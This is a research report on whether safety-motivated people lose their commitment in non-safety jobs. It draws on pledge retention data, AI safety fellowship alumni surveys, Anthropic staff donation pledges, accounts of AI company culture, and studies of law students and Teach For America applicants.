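Some of the apparent acceleration may come from better bookkeeping. Once a pledger entered a monthly gift, the database used to keep counting it until they cancelled the entry, even if they had stopped paying. Such entries made up about 20% of the relevant recorded donations in 2023–2024. The organisation now counts a recurring gift only if the pledger has confirmed it within the past 12 months. Whitfield had expected this rule to lower the floor when applied to old records.

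### Not recording and not giving

Pledgers don't have to report their donations, and some have given for as long as ten years while reporting almost nothing. First-year recording rates are also a poor measure of enthusiasm. They were unusually high for people who pledged in 2020 and 2021, probably in part because more of them gave through Giving What We Can's website, which records gifts automatically.

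Very few people formally resign from the 10% Pledge. In 2023 and 2024, 103 pledges ended, compared with about 8,300 taken by the end of 2022, which is around 0.6% a year. Someone who loses interest can stop giving and say nothing, so the organisation has to ask people who record no donations whether they still give.

About 65% of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded no donation that year. When Giving What We Can surveyed a sample of pledgers, only about 10% of the non-recorders replied, compared with 37% of the others. Of the 48 non-recorders who replied, 28 said they had given to highly effective charities. The 48 had given an average of about $4,500 each that they hadn't recorded. If the other non-recorders had given as much on average, the database would have been missing nearly $25 million for one year, which the staff found implausible.

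They followed up by email with 50 of the non-recorders who hadn't replied, and also contacted 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six people gave a figure, and all six said zero. By Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, a difference this large from the first survey would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

That result depends on leaving out two more people who replied that they had given. Whitfield excluded them because one wasn't sure how much had gone to highly effective charities and the other didn't state an amount. If both count as donors, the same test gives a probability of about 13%, which is weak evidence of any difference. It is still plausible that people who have broken a promise are less willing to answer questions about it.

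Based on the two surveys, between about 40% and 73% of pledgers donated to highly effective charities in 2023. The share is about 40% if hardly any of the people who ignored the first survey gave, and about 73% if they gave as often as those who replied but hadn't recorded donations. Whitfield thinks the true share is much closer to 40%. Whitfield's best guess is that pledgers gave 14% more than they recorded, so the unrecorded amount is probably modest either way.

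Someone who gives nothing for a year may still intend to keep the pledge. Most people who answered the follow-up said they planned to give later or had too little income. A pledger who is between jobs can't give now and may give again after finding work. However, people who still mean to keep their promise are probably more likely to reply, so the respondents' reasons can't be generalized to people who didn't reply.

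Low income is a weaker excuse for not donating when a safety-motivated person has a well-paid non-safety job, though they might be doing safety research instead. The pledge data make it unlikely that a promise alone keeps most people giving, but they don't measure how many of the people who stopped giving had also stopped caring.

### Why people who upgrade from a trial stay longer

The 2025 evaluation found that people who had taken a Trial Pledge before the 10% Pledge had much better retention than the average 10% pledger. Mainly because of this finding, Giving What We Can raised its estimate of the value of a trial from about $2,000 to $5,000.

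The trial itself could lead people to make a larger pledge. Someone who has given 3% of their income for a year has set up the payments, learned to live on the rest, and found out whether they mind, so a larger pledge is easier to make.

But few trials lead to an upgrade. Of 4,892 trials that began between 2014 and 2023 and ended before 2025, Giving What We Can matched 490, or 10%, to an active 10% Pledge. In 352 cases, the person took the 10% Pledge within a year of the trial's end. The share of people who upgrade is somewhat higher, because anyone who took three trials counts three times in the total. Most people who found they disliked giving had the chance to leave before making a lifelong promise, and this selection effect alone could make upgraders look more committed.

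The comparison also depends on when the count starts. People who go straight to the 10% Pledge go through the awkward first year of giving during the pledge, while those who upgrade from a trial pledge have already been through it. On Whitfield's curve, the number of people recording a donation falls by 51% over the first five years. If the count starts a year later, when many have already stopped, the five-year fall is only 36%. The later start alone produces this difference, without any trial.

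A fairer comparison would match upgraders with direct pledgers of similar age and income who had already given for a year. Better still, Giving What We Can could randomly suggest a trial to half the people considering a pledge and the full pledge to the other half. It would then need to follow everyone, because counting only upgraders would leave out people who stopped after a trial but would otherwise have taken the full pledge. If the trial half gave more over ten years, the difference could be attributed to the trial.

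### Shares pledged by Anthropic's founders and staff

The pledges made at Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, come from a group more like the people this report is about. Many of its staff care about AI risk, and some of them do jobs such as recruiting. Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) that nearly 30 employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco early that year.

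All seven Anthropic co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion each, which would make the combined promise worth about $21 billion. That estimate predated talks that valued the company at $350 billion. After a February funding round valued it at $380 billion, Transformer put the promise at nearly $38 billion. The sum rose because the founders' shares gained value, while the promised percentage stayed the same, and it could fall just as fast.

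Other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, and the company has promised to match them. Fore doesn't give the terms of the match, which greatly affect what can be learned from a pledge. If the company adds one dollar for every dollar of shares, an employee who backs out keeps one dollar and charity loses two. With a three-to-one match, charity loses four. A generous match is therefore a strong reason to keep a promise, but it may also attract people who wouldn't have made one otherwise. If a company offered better terms to its early staff than to later ones, a difference in how much the two groups gave could come from the terms rather than how much they cared.

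How firmly a pledge binds a donor depends on whether they still own the shares. An owner can break a public pledge, though doing so can be embarrassing. A donor-advised fund is an account to which people give money or shares irrevocably for charity while continuing to recommend where the money goes. Because donors can't take the shares back for personal use, the fund is a possible safeguard for people who expect to care less in future. However, it doesn't commit the money to AI safety, so a donor who stops worrying about AI can recommend grants to other causes, such as opera, or leave the money in the account for years.

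Fore and Transformer describe the founders' 80% as a pledge, and neither mentions a legal arrangement to enforce it. Three prominent people at the company, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, have also taken Giving What We Can's pledge, which is equally unenforceable.

Until staff can sell their shares, low donations are weak evidence about their intentions. In late February 2026 Anthropic began a sale in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, and Transformer expected a stock market listing within about a year. The $6 billion was a limit on sales, not a measure of donations, and neither article reports how much of the pledged stock had reached charities.

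Would-be buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell their shares. Waiting is reasonable for someone who expects the shares to rise and wants to give more later. But someone who is losing interest in giving can offer the same reason, and for a few years it will be hard to tell the two apart.

It is also unclear how much would go to AI safety. Amodei presented the founders' promise as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth, and they could keep it in full by giving everything to poor households. Transformer expects some of the staff's money to go to global health charities, and some to groups that test AI models, do alignment research or design rules that companies can accept. It thinks groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to get much. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, doesn't accept money from AI companies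 or their executives.

Transformer reports one small sum that staff have already given, $401,250 from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters regard as champions of AI safety. The donations show that some staff act on their concern with their own money, but not how many do or whether they work on safety. Even a large donation would not settle whether the shares a donor keeps bias their judgement about the company.

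There are good reasons to doubt that the larger sums will arrive soon. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give little or nothing in the early years, partly because they are busy. Critics of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have noted that most signers haven't yet followed through. The money can also vanish, as the FTX collapse showed, although Jeff Kaufman, who leads a biosecurity team and has written about the expected donations, argues that gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares wouldn't be clawed back as FTX grants were.

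Callahan still expects the founders to give eventually, because they can hardly spend such fortunes and are unlikely to want to leave everything to their children. Dustin Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg set a precedent when they created large philanthropic organisations around the time Facebook went public, while they were still building their careers. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of EA, also trusts Anthropic's staff to mostly keep their word, because they seem to him morally motivated.

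Callahan's argument works much better for founders than for ordinary employees. On Transformer's figures, a founder who gave away 80% would keep well over $1 billion and could still buy anything that money normally buys. An engineer who pledged half of $2 million in shares would have to choose between keeping the pledge and buying a house in San Francisco. If the engineer then gave the million dollars to AI safety, that would be much stronger evidence of commitment than a founder giving billions.

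## What is known about people trained in AI safety

People who have finished an AI safety course or fellowship are more like Ruth than most EA members or pledgers are, because they have spent weeks or months on AI safety. Several programmes have tried to find out where their graduates went, mainly to see whether the training had worked, so they counted how many had safety jobs. The selective fellowships usually report about 80%. Hardly anyone has asked the other graduates whether they still care about AI safety.

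### How 18 people became 123

In 2022 BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, offered places on its alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. Staff judged from CVs and application forms that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked up the same people on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent them a survey. They concluded that 123 (36%) were by then working on AI safety more or less full-time.

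The increase from 18 to 123 is large, but it measures people entering the field. Measuring retention would require knowing what happened to the original 18. BlueDot sorts the 105 extra people by the plans they wrote on their application forms, which makes sense only if they are 105 individual newcomers and all of the original 18 are still in the field. If so, nobody left in about two years. That would be encouraging, but even if each of the 18 had a 15% chance of leaving in that time, there would be about a 5% chance that all of them stayed. And if the staff simply subtracted 18 from 123, some of the original group may have left and been replaced.

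Some of the remaining 219 people may never have attended, so it would be wrong to call the whole group dropouts. BlueDot counts everyone it offered a place, and in 2022 it had no reliable record of who came to the sessions or did the reading. If 60 of the 342 never attended and none of those 60 went into AI safety, the share of actual participants who did would be 44%.

Others had no commitment to lose, such as someone who took the course out of curiosity and then went back to accounting. Even among the 105 newcomers who did enter the field, 20 had said when they applied that they planned a different career or had no career plans. The proportion was probably higher among those who didn't enter it.

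The other 85 newcomers had wanted to work on AI safety from the start but weren't yet doing so. A count in 2022 would have placed them outside the field, along with people who were only curious about it. Of the 324 people outside the field then, about a third had entered it within two years. Not having a safety job at one moment is therefore weak evidence about what someone will do next, at least among people who have just taken a course.

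### The fellowships that report 80%

Fellowships are harder to get into than BlueDot's course, and more of their alumni end up in the field. When MATS advertised its ninth programme, it reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It reported the same share for alumni in general in a later advertisement, when it had trained 446 fellows. MATS didn't explain its method in either advertisement. In a comment on an earlier survey, it said it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, since this is usually public. The 80% probably comes from that search.

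Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reached the same figure for a wider group. Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and judged that around 80% were working in AI safety. There was no formal definition of "working in AI safety", and when a commenter asked about it, Clay admitted to having eyeballed the answer. Clay calls the result directional, and there are reasons to think it is somewhat high:

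- The profiles include people who were still in a fellowship, and who were therefore in AI safety for the time being. If they made up 15% of the profiles and Clay counted them all, the share among people who had finished would be about 76%.
- Clay could find only those who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. An alum who has lost interest and works at a bank has less reason to mention it. For MATS, Clay found 218 profiles, roughly half the number of fellows the programme reports.
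- 72 of the 647 people did another fellowship after the one Clay was looking at. Some of those counted as working in the field may have been on another temporary place.

Clay found the similar figure at MATS somewhat reassuring. But a third of Clay's profiles are of MATS fellows, so the two estimates partly describe the same people.

Both also mix people who finished several years ago with people who finished recently, so neither gives a retention rate. If 95% of last year's fellows and 60% of those from four years ago were in the field, the overall figure could be 80%. Clay says someone else could use the data to work out what share were still in AI safety after one, two and three years.

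The 80% also reflects whom the fellowships choose. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has written that producing a researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out along the way. MATS can report low losses partly because it picks people who have already got through the early stages. For its summer 2026 programme, it made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants. We can't apply the 80% to the roughly 2,080 who got no offer.

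MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies, from roughly a quarter of the people it had trained by then. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer. It gives results by cohort for 106 of the respondents. If we add up the cohorts, 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), so at least 81 of the 106 would have to be in both groups.

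A researcher on Anthropic's safety team might reasonably count as both, but it is hard to believe that three quarters of the respondents had jobs like that. The analysis also contradicts itself, since its written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+". The most likely explanation is that someone miscoded the answers. Until MATS corrects the error, the survey adds very little to the other figures.

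### What the missing alumni could change

In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS received responses from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of those respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, with 49% working or interning on it and 29% doing independent research.

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all, and about 85 didn't answer. Fifty-six of the 72 did alignment work. If q is the share of the silent 85 who also did, the share among all alumni is

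(56 + 85q) / 157

| Share of non-respondents doing alignment work | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A quarter | 49% |
| Half | 63% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Based on the survey alone, the true share could therefore be anywhere between about 36% and 90%. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the people who didn't answer.

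Earlier evidence about people missing from the data is mixed. When West looked up 39 EA staff whom an automatic search had missed, most were still involved. But when Giving What We Can followed up with pledgers who hadn't answered its survey, the six who gave a figure had all donated nothing. MATS's later figure of 80% suggests that alumni who didn't answer its survey were about as likely to be working in the field as those who did. For the first four programmes to reach 80%, about 82% of the non-respondents would have to be in the field. However, the later figure includes newer cohorts and may use a broader definition, since it covers security, whereas the survey asked about alignment.

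The survey probably missed some people who had gone to build more powerful AI. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, compared with about 56 working on alignment. In the comments on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), someone from MATS put the ratio of alignment to capabilities at only eight to one, based on records that follow alumni's careers over time. Later cohorts may have gone into capabilities more often, or people may have moved there after the survey. Alumni in such jobs may also have been reluctant to tell a safety programme about them.

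Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), commissioned by the camp's organisers, surveyed everyone who had taken part in this part-time research programme. Only 24 of 249 replied, a response rate far below 46%. Seventeen of them worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, one had left the field, and one was still hoping to enter. By the same calculation, the share of all participants doing at least some AI safety work could be anywhere from 7% to 97%.

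Arb traced 101 participants from three of the camps through their publications rather than relying on the survey. About two thirds had written something about AI or AI safety, including blog posts, and about half had a publication on one of these subjects. This method avoids the problem of people who don't reply, but it measures whether people write about AI, not whether they work on safety. It would count an academic who publishes a paper on making image recognition faster but miss an engineer who tests models for deception in her spare time and never writes it up.

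### The people who didn't get safety jobs

If 80% of fellows work in AI safety, about 20% don't. Clay estimated that around 30 of the 647 people (4.5%) were at frontier labs but not on safety teams. If Clay counted none of them as working in AI safety, they make up nearly a quarter of those outside the field. With 80% in safety, the eight-to-one ratio from MATS would put 10% of alumni in capabilities work, or half of those outside the field. The others could be working anywhere, including at universities or hospitals.

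Even the people in capabilities jobs are hard to classify. Three alumni of MATS's early programmes said in the 2024 survey that they worked on capabilities, though two responded too late to be included in the published statistics. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" (pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text). Another was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Only the third, who was on Anthropic's pretraining team, described a plainly non-safety job, and we can't tell from that description what the person hoped to achieve there.

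For most people outside the field, the evidence consists of a few sentences they wrote themselves. One MATS respondent, a postdoc working on topics other than alignment, wrote: "In my spare time, I continue to think about alignment research." The postdoc hasn't dropped out, and nothing here suggests value drift, though anyone counting only safety jobs would treat this person as lost. But thinking about alignment in spare time takes little effort, and we don't know whether it led to a paper or a job application, or whether it was still going on a year later.

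Another respondent had been applying for years to every safety position compatible with their constraints. They had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would do much good even if they got a job. This person lacked an opportunity. Their doubt could be a sound judgement of their abilities, or a sign that repeated rejection had started to make them lose interest. We can't tell which from one survey answer, and they might have answered differently after a job offer.

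Training can also put people off. Most respondents spoke very well of the other trainees, but one wrote that MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. They added that the realisation might be for the better and that MATS wasn't the only cause. If someone like that now works in a bank, their commitment fell before they took the job, and a study that started on their first day there would have missed the change.

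In the 2024 survey, 39% of alumni said job recommendations would help them, which suggests that some were still looking for work. Just over half had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Kidd has acknowledged that the best option for many rejected fellowship applicants is a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job, and that this can be deeply unsatisfying for people who think very powerful AI is near. These applicants would be taking a non-safety job because of their commitment, to build skills they could use later.

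Job counts can also overstate commitment, since they include people who stay only for the salary. They also go out of date. *Alumni outcomes*, a page about ERA's fellowship in Cambridge, lists Claire Dennis under the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile on the same page says Dennis now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Whether that counts as leaving a safety job depends on what the work involves. The page names only 27 of the more than 200 people the fellowship has supported, all chosen because they are active in the field, so it can't be used to estimate how many alumni are not.

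Newer reports don't settle this point either, because their follow-up ends too early. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for safety research, surveyed its 26 participants on the last day of its June 2026 programme. Six had safety jobs waiting, all arranged before the course began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply, and one was moving into a related field. Their average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them had risen from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

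But participants gave these answers at the end of five good weeks, when it is easy to be confident. The 19 people who wanted a safety job and didn't yet have one are a nearly ideal group for studying commitment, and their answers in June 2028 would be much more useful than those from June 2026. MATS spoke to 18 of the people who had stayed on for extra months of research in 2024, but this was about five months after the programme, when few could have settled into another career.

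Larger surveys of the field have the opposite problem because they start with the people who stayed. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, asked people in 2020 and 2023 what had led them into work on catastrophic risks. In 2023, 60% named a programme funded by Bergal's team at the organisation among their four main influences. The respondents already worked in the field or seemed likely to. If a programme had inspired 50 people to stay and 500 others had lost interest within a year, the survey's respondents would have come from the 50.

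None of these follow-ups reports how many people outside safety jobs donate, volunteer or want to come back. Arb comes closest because it counts side projects, but it combines them with jobs in a single figure. Arb also suggests that someone find out whether the participants who never moved into AI safety lacked interest or lacked funding.

### A study that could answer the question

To find out whether non-safety jobs erode commitment, researchers would need a panel study, in which they ask the same people the same questions repeatedly over several years. It should begin before participants know what job they will get. The last round of fellowship selection would be a good place to recruit them. At MATS in 2026, about 600 people reached that stage for some 120 places, so one programme could supply several hundred capable people who had shown they wanted to do safety work but were about to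 do something else.

At the start, the researchers would record each person's beliefs about AI risk, the time and money they already gave to reducing it, their savings and debts, and how many of their friends worked in the field. They could also ask what pay cut each person would accept for a safety job. Someone who would give up 40% of their salary in the first year but only 5% in the fourth has probably changed, even if they call themselves "very concerned" both times. If they have had a child since the first survey, the researchers should also ask whether they would take a safety job with no pay cut, because the answer helps separate value drift from lifestyle drift.

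Researchers would then question participants every year for perhaps ten years about their actual tasks at work, donations, volunteering, advocacy and job applications, and about whether their view of the risk had changed and why. Receipts could confirm the donations. Yearly answers would also show whether a participant's view of the risk changed before or after she stopped volunteering.

An independent team should survey the alumni, rather than the programmes that trained them. Alumni may need the programmes again, and 21 respondents to the 2025 MATS survey credited the programme with a reference from a mentor. Few people would tell a possible referee that they had stopped caring about AI risk. An independent team could promise confidentiality, pay people to reply, and put extra effort into finding a random sample of those who don't reply. LinkedIn could supply missing job titles, but it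 wouldn't show people's motives.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of people in safety jobs and 30% of those in other jobs drop out within five years. To detect the difference as reliably as in West's calculation for CEA, each group would need about

7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290 people

If 30% of participants stopped replying by the fifth year, the researchers would have to recruit about 415 people in each group, which several fellowships could do together.

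A larger sample alone wouldn't remove the selection effect in who gets hired. Kidd has discussed a version of MATS that picks fellows at random from its applicants and measures the results after 6 to 18 months. This would reliably measure the effect of the fellowship. It would be much less useful for measuring the effect of the job, because some fellows would still take non-safety jobs and some applicants who weren't picked would find safety jobs anyway.

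Suppose MATS assigned places by lottery, and winning a place raised a person's chance of getting a safety job from 40% to 70%. If dropout rates differed by ten points between safety and non-safety jobs, they would differ by only three points between lottery winners and losers. Detecting that three-point difference would take about 3,200 people in each group, and MATS would need 27 cohorts of 120 fellows to reach that many winners.

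A more practical approach is to compare people who seemed equally committed at the start, especially those who missed out on safety jobs for reasons that had little to do with commitment. An applicant who was offered a safety job but couldn't get a visa is a better comparison for someone who took one than an applicant every employer rejected. There may not be many such people, and losing a job over a visa could itself be discouraging.

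The programmes could learn something much sooner by contacting people they have already traced. BlueDot could ask the 219 people on its list who weren't working on AI safety whether they had ever wanted to, what they had done about it in the past year, and whether they would take a safety job now. Many wouldn't answer, and without a record of how they felt in 2022, BlueDot couldn't tell from the replies who had changed. But it would learn the minimum number who still want to help.

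## How the work itself sustains or displaces safety goals

An ordinary job mostly takes time away from safety goals, while a job at an AI company can also change a person's view of what would make AI safer. Ruth works on fraud detection at a payments company, where nobody has tried to talk her out of worrying about AI. If her concern fades, a likely reason is that the job takes up the time and attention she used to give it. At an AI company, she would meet colleagues who have thought hard about the danger and have reasons for continuing their work.

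### Hours and access

Most people can find perhaps four to eight spare hours a week, but the safety work they can do also depends on when those hours come. A nurse who works three twelve-hour shifts a week has whole days free and could use one to run an experiment, unless she needs to sleep after a night shift. A bank manager with just as many free hours may get them in short stretches after nine in the evening, which are enough for reading or answering a government consultation but make research hard. A machine learning lecturer can study safety during paid hours, which is probably the biggest advantage of an academic job.

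Many technology firms also claim rights over what their employees invent, sometimes even at home, so Ruth should read her contract before she publishes a tool she built on a Sunday.

Academics complain more about access to models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any computer science department has. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models, and that some feel their work is less relevant without access.

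The gap in access between AI company employees and outsiders is smaller than it seems, because some employees report having little more access than academics. Anyone can also download fairly capable models and experiment on them. A billing engineer at an AI company may even be less free to research and publish than Ruth, who can test public models for deceptive behaviour and publish whatever she finds. The engineer may see much more, but most of it is confidential, and the employer may treat an outside project on the same subject as a conflict of interest.

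### What earns promotion

Academics can choose their topics, but until they get tenure they need papers and research grants to keep their jobs. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer. Publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. An untenured academic who expects very powerful AI within two years may have to keep writing papers despite thinking them a poor use of time.

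Fashion also affects whether academics work on safety. Krueger said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", whereas Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". A lecturer who dropped the subject in 2018 and one who took it up in 2026 could both have been protecting their careers, so an academic's choice of topic is weak evidence of whether they are committed to safety.

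Ruth earns promotion at the payments company by stopping fraud. A more senior job would probably take up some of her free evenings, as it would for a nurse who becomes a ward manager, but neither of them has a professional reason to believe that AI is safe.

AI companies promote non-safety staff for making models more capable or selling more of them. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is a rare first-hand account from a safety-motivated person in such a job. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, largely out of a belief that people who understood the risks of AI should be the ones developing it. Zarkesh first trained models to operate computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team, but quit after nearly two years, partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

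The job seems to have changed Zarkesh's beliefs about how to reduce AI risk, but there is no sign in the letter that Zarkesh came to care less about it. A survey that measured commitment with the question "How worried are you about AI?" would have missed the change in beliefs.

### What colleagues treat as normal

At a hospital or a payments company, a safety-motivated person's colleagues may have no opinion about catastrophic AI risk. Such colleagues give the person no reason to change their mind, but they don't remind them of the risk either.

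Staff at AI companies often talk about AI safety. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes many former colleagues as terrified of the systems they are building. They feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere close to resignation, in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. In such an office, it is normal to fear a catastrophe and still keep working.

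Zarkesh explains how shared beliefs can make it easier for people to carry on with their work. Anthropic justifies building more powerful models largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. If its staff came to think more highly of OpenAI, that justification would weaken, and they might have to conclude that their own work was doing harm. This gives them a motive to keep thinking badly of their competitors. When clever, well-meaning colleagues all share this motive, nobody is in a good position to point it out.

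According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, Zarkesh called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while still working there, but did not realise that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies. An employee can apparently notice conformity without recognising which of the shared beliefs are wrong.

### What staff may say in public

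A payments company is unlikely to mind what Ruth writes about superintelligence, as long as she doesn't criticise its own fraud model. Academics are even freer to write what they think. Staff at AI companies need to be more careful, and the limits affect both what they say about their work and which work they do. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected to be refused permission to publish had little reason to start a project. According to the article, OpenAI also set a much lower bar for saying how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides.

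Some people can negotiate the terms of a job before they start. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a major funder of AI safety to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith and Anthropic agreed beforehand that the company would have to approve public writing about the job itself, but not about AI in general. Carlsmith still expected some informal pressure, and promised to treat a serious reduction in public writing as a strong reason to leave.

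Carlsmith was already a well-known writer on AI risk, and a new graduate joining the sales team probably couldn't get such terms. But open dissent does happen at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that after Coxon resigned, key staff still there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who had managed Benton and puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. It is much less clear whether a junior employee outside the safety teams could say the same without consequences.

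### Whether jobs change people or changing people choose jobs

If staff at AI companies are less keen on slowing AI down than academics are, working there may have changed their views, or people who were already less keen may have been more likely to join. Surveying people once before they start the job helps, but it isn't enough, because their views may already be changing. Suppose an engineer rates the importance of reducing AI risk at 9 out of 10, then 8 a year later, joins an AI company, and rates it at 7 after a year there. With only the last two answers, researchers would blame the job for the one-point fall. The first answer shows that the rating was already falling at the same rate before the engineer joined. Researchers therefore need at least two measurements from before the job, or a group of similar people whose jobs were decided almost by chance.

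Zarkesh reports recognising the extent of the motivated reasoning only after quitting Anthropic, as we would expect if the workplace had been causing it. But the doubts had started earlier, and after leaving, Zarkesh spent three months having hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, safety researchers and journalists. Those conversations might also have changed the mind of someone who still worked at Anthropic.

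### Law students who end up at corporate firms

Researchers have had more chances to study this problem in other professions, such as law. Many students enter law school hoping to represent poor clients, civil rights groups or other public interest clients, but then take jobs at corporate firms. Legal scholars call this "public-interest drift".

We learn little about why people switch by counting how many do. If 30 out of 100 students enter law school planning to work in the public interest and only 15 of them graduate into such jobs, law school may have changed the values of the other 15. But perhaps only 15 jobs were available, or some of the 30 were never very serious. One could ask all 30 whether they would choose a corporate firm or a public interest organisation if both offered them a job at the same salary. If 28 of the 30 still chose the public interest job, most of the loss came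 from pay or a lack of openings.

An experiment at New York University's law school shows that career choices can shift without any difference in what students are taught. Field (2009), in *Educational debt burden and career choice*, studied admitted students who received one of two financial aid packages by lottery:

- Under the loan package, students borrowed the money for tuition, and the school repaid the loan if they went into public interest law.
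- Under the tuition package, the school paid the tuition, and students had to reimburse it if they did something else.

The packages had the same monetary value. If tuition came to $100,000, for instance, then under either package a graduate who went into public interest law would end up paying nothing, and one who joined a corporate firm would owe $100,000. But only students with the loan package were in debt during law school.

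Students with the tuition package entered public interest law at a rate roughly a third higher, or somewhat more. This is a relative difference, so its importance depends on the starting rate. An increase of a third could mean a rise from 9% to 12% or from 30% to 40%.

Students who learned the lottery outcome before deciding whether to enrol were twice as likely to enrol if they had won the tuition package. In those years the package could have attracted more students who already wanted public interest careers, as well as influencing students once they arrived. Comparing only students who learned the outcome after enrolling avoids this problem, because the package can't have affected who came.

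Both groups attended the same school, so its culture can't explain the difference between them. Field's experiment shows that something else affects job choice, though culture may also have an effect. This is a reason to be careful about inferring an engineer's commitment to AI safety from their job. Two equally committed people can choose differently because one of them feels in debt, even when the money involved is the same.

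People's actual finances also affect which jobs they take. *Constrained After College* studied the effect of debt using a change at a highly selective university, which replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants in the early 2000s. Debt led graduates to choose substantially higher-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest work. A new PhD who leaves academic safety research for a bank may therefore be doing so because of loans, and may be just as concerned about AI as before.

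### Teachers just above and just below the line

Teach For America places graduates for two years in schools in poor areas of the United States. Like applicants to safety fellowships, its applicants are mostly young, have strong academic records and want to work on a social problem, and most of them get turned down. Since 2007 it has scored finalists and used a cut-off to decide whom to admit.

In *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, Mo and Conn (2018) used that cut-off to separate selection from influence. The strongest applicants may differ from the weakest in many ways, but applicants who just pass are nearly the same as those who just fail. If those two groups' attitudes differ clearly several years later, the likely cause is what happened after the decision.

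Not everyone who gets an offer accepts it, so the usual calculation for such a study is

effect of taking part = jump in the outcome at the cut-off / jump in participation at the cut-off

If passing the cut-off raised participation by 60 percentage points and agreement with a statement by 6 points, the estimated effect of taking part would be 10 points. The estimate applies only to applicants near the cut-off whose participation depended on which side of it they fell.

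Of the 120,417 finalists who had applied between 2007 and 2015, more than 32,000 answered the survey, which ran from October 2015 to March 2016. The main analysis left out the two latest cohorts, who were still teaching. Those who had taken part were more likely to think the American economic and political system unfair, and to blame poverty on injustice rather than on poor people's own choices. They also showed less prejudice. Mo and Conn call the effects large and durable. The earliest participants had been out of the programme for about six years when they were surveyed.

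*The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) used the same kind of cut-off to study careers, and found that taking part in Teach For America made people more likely to work in education later. Mo told Vanderbilt University (2017) that the changes in belief didn't arise simply because the programme picked people who already held those views.

The design supports that claim, but the unequal response rates make it somewhat less certain. In the main cohorts, 27.1% of former participants completed the survey, compared with 17.9% of the other applicants. Respondents resembled the full group of finalists in most recorded characteristics, although a larger share were white. But those records can't show whether former participants who had kept their enthusiasm were more likely to reply.

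A modest difference in response rates could create a gap between the groups. Suppose 40% of former participants and 40% of the other applicants think the system unfair, so teaching had no effect. If 34% of the former participants with that view reply, and 22.5% of the rest do, their overall response rate is 27%, and half of those who reply think the system unfair. If opinion doesn't affect whether the other applicants reply, 40% of those who reply will think so. The survey would then show a 10-point gap even though teaching made no difference, but nothing suggests that this happened.

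Even if the whole gap is real, it could have two causes. Teaching in a poor school may have made participants more concerned about injustice, or being rejected or working elsewhere may have made the other applicants less concerned. A comparison at the cut-off measures only the difference between the groups, so researchers would need to know what both groups thought before the decision to tell which cause was responsible. This matters for people who miss out on safety jobs, because if teaching explains the whole gap, the rejected applicants may care as much as they ever did.

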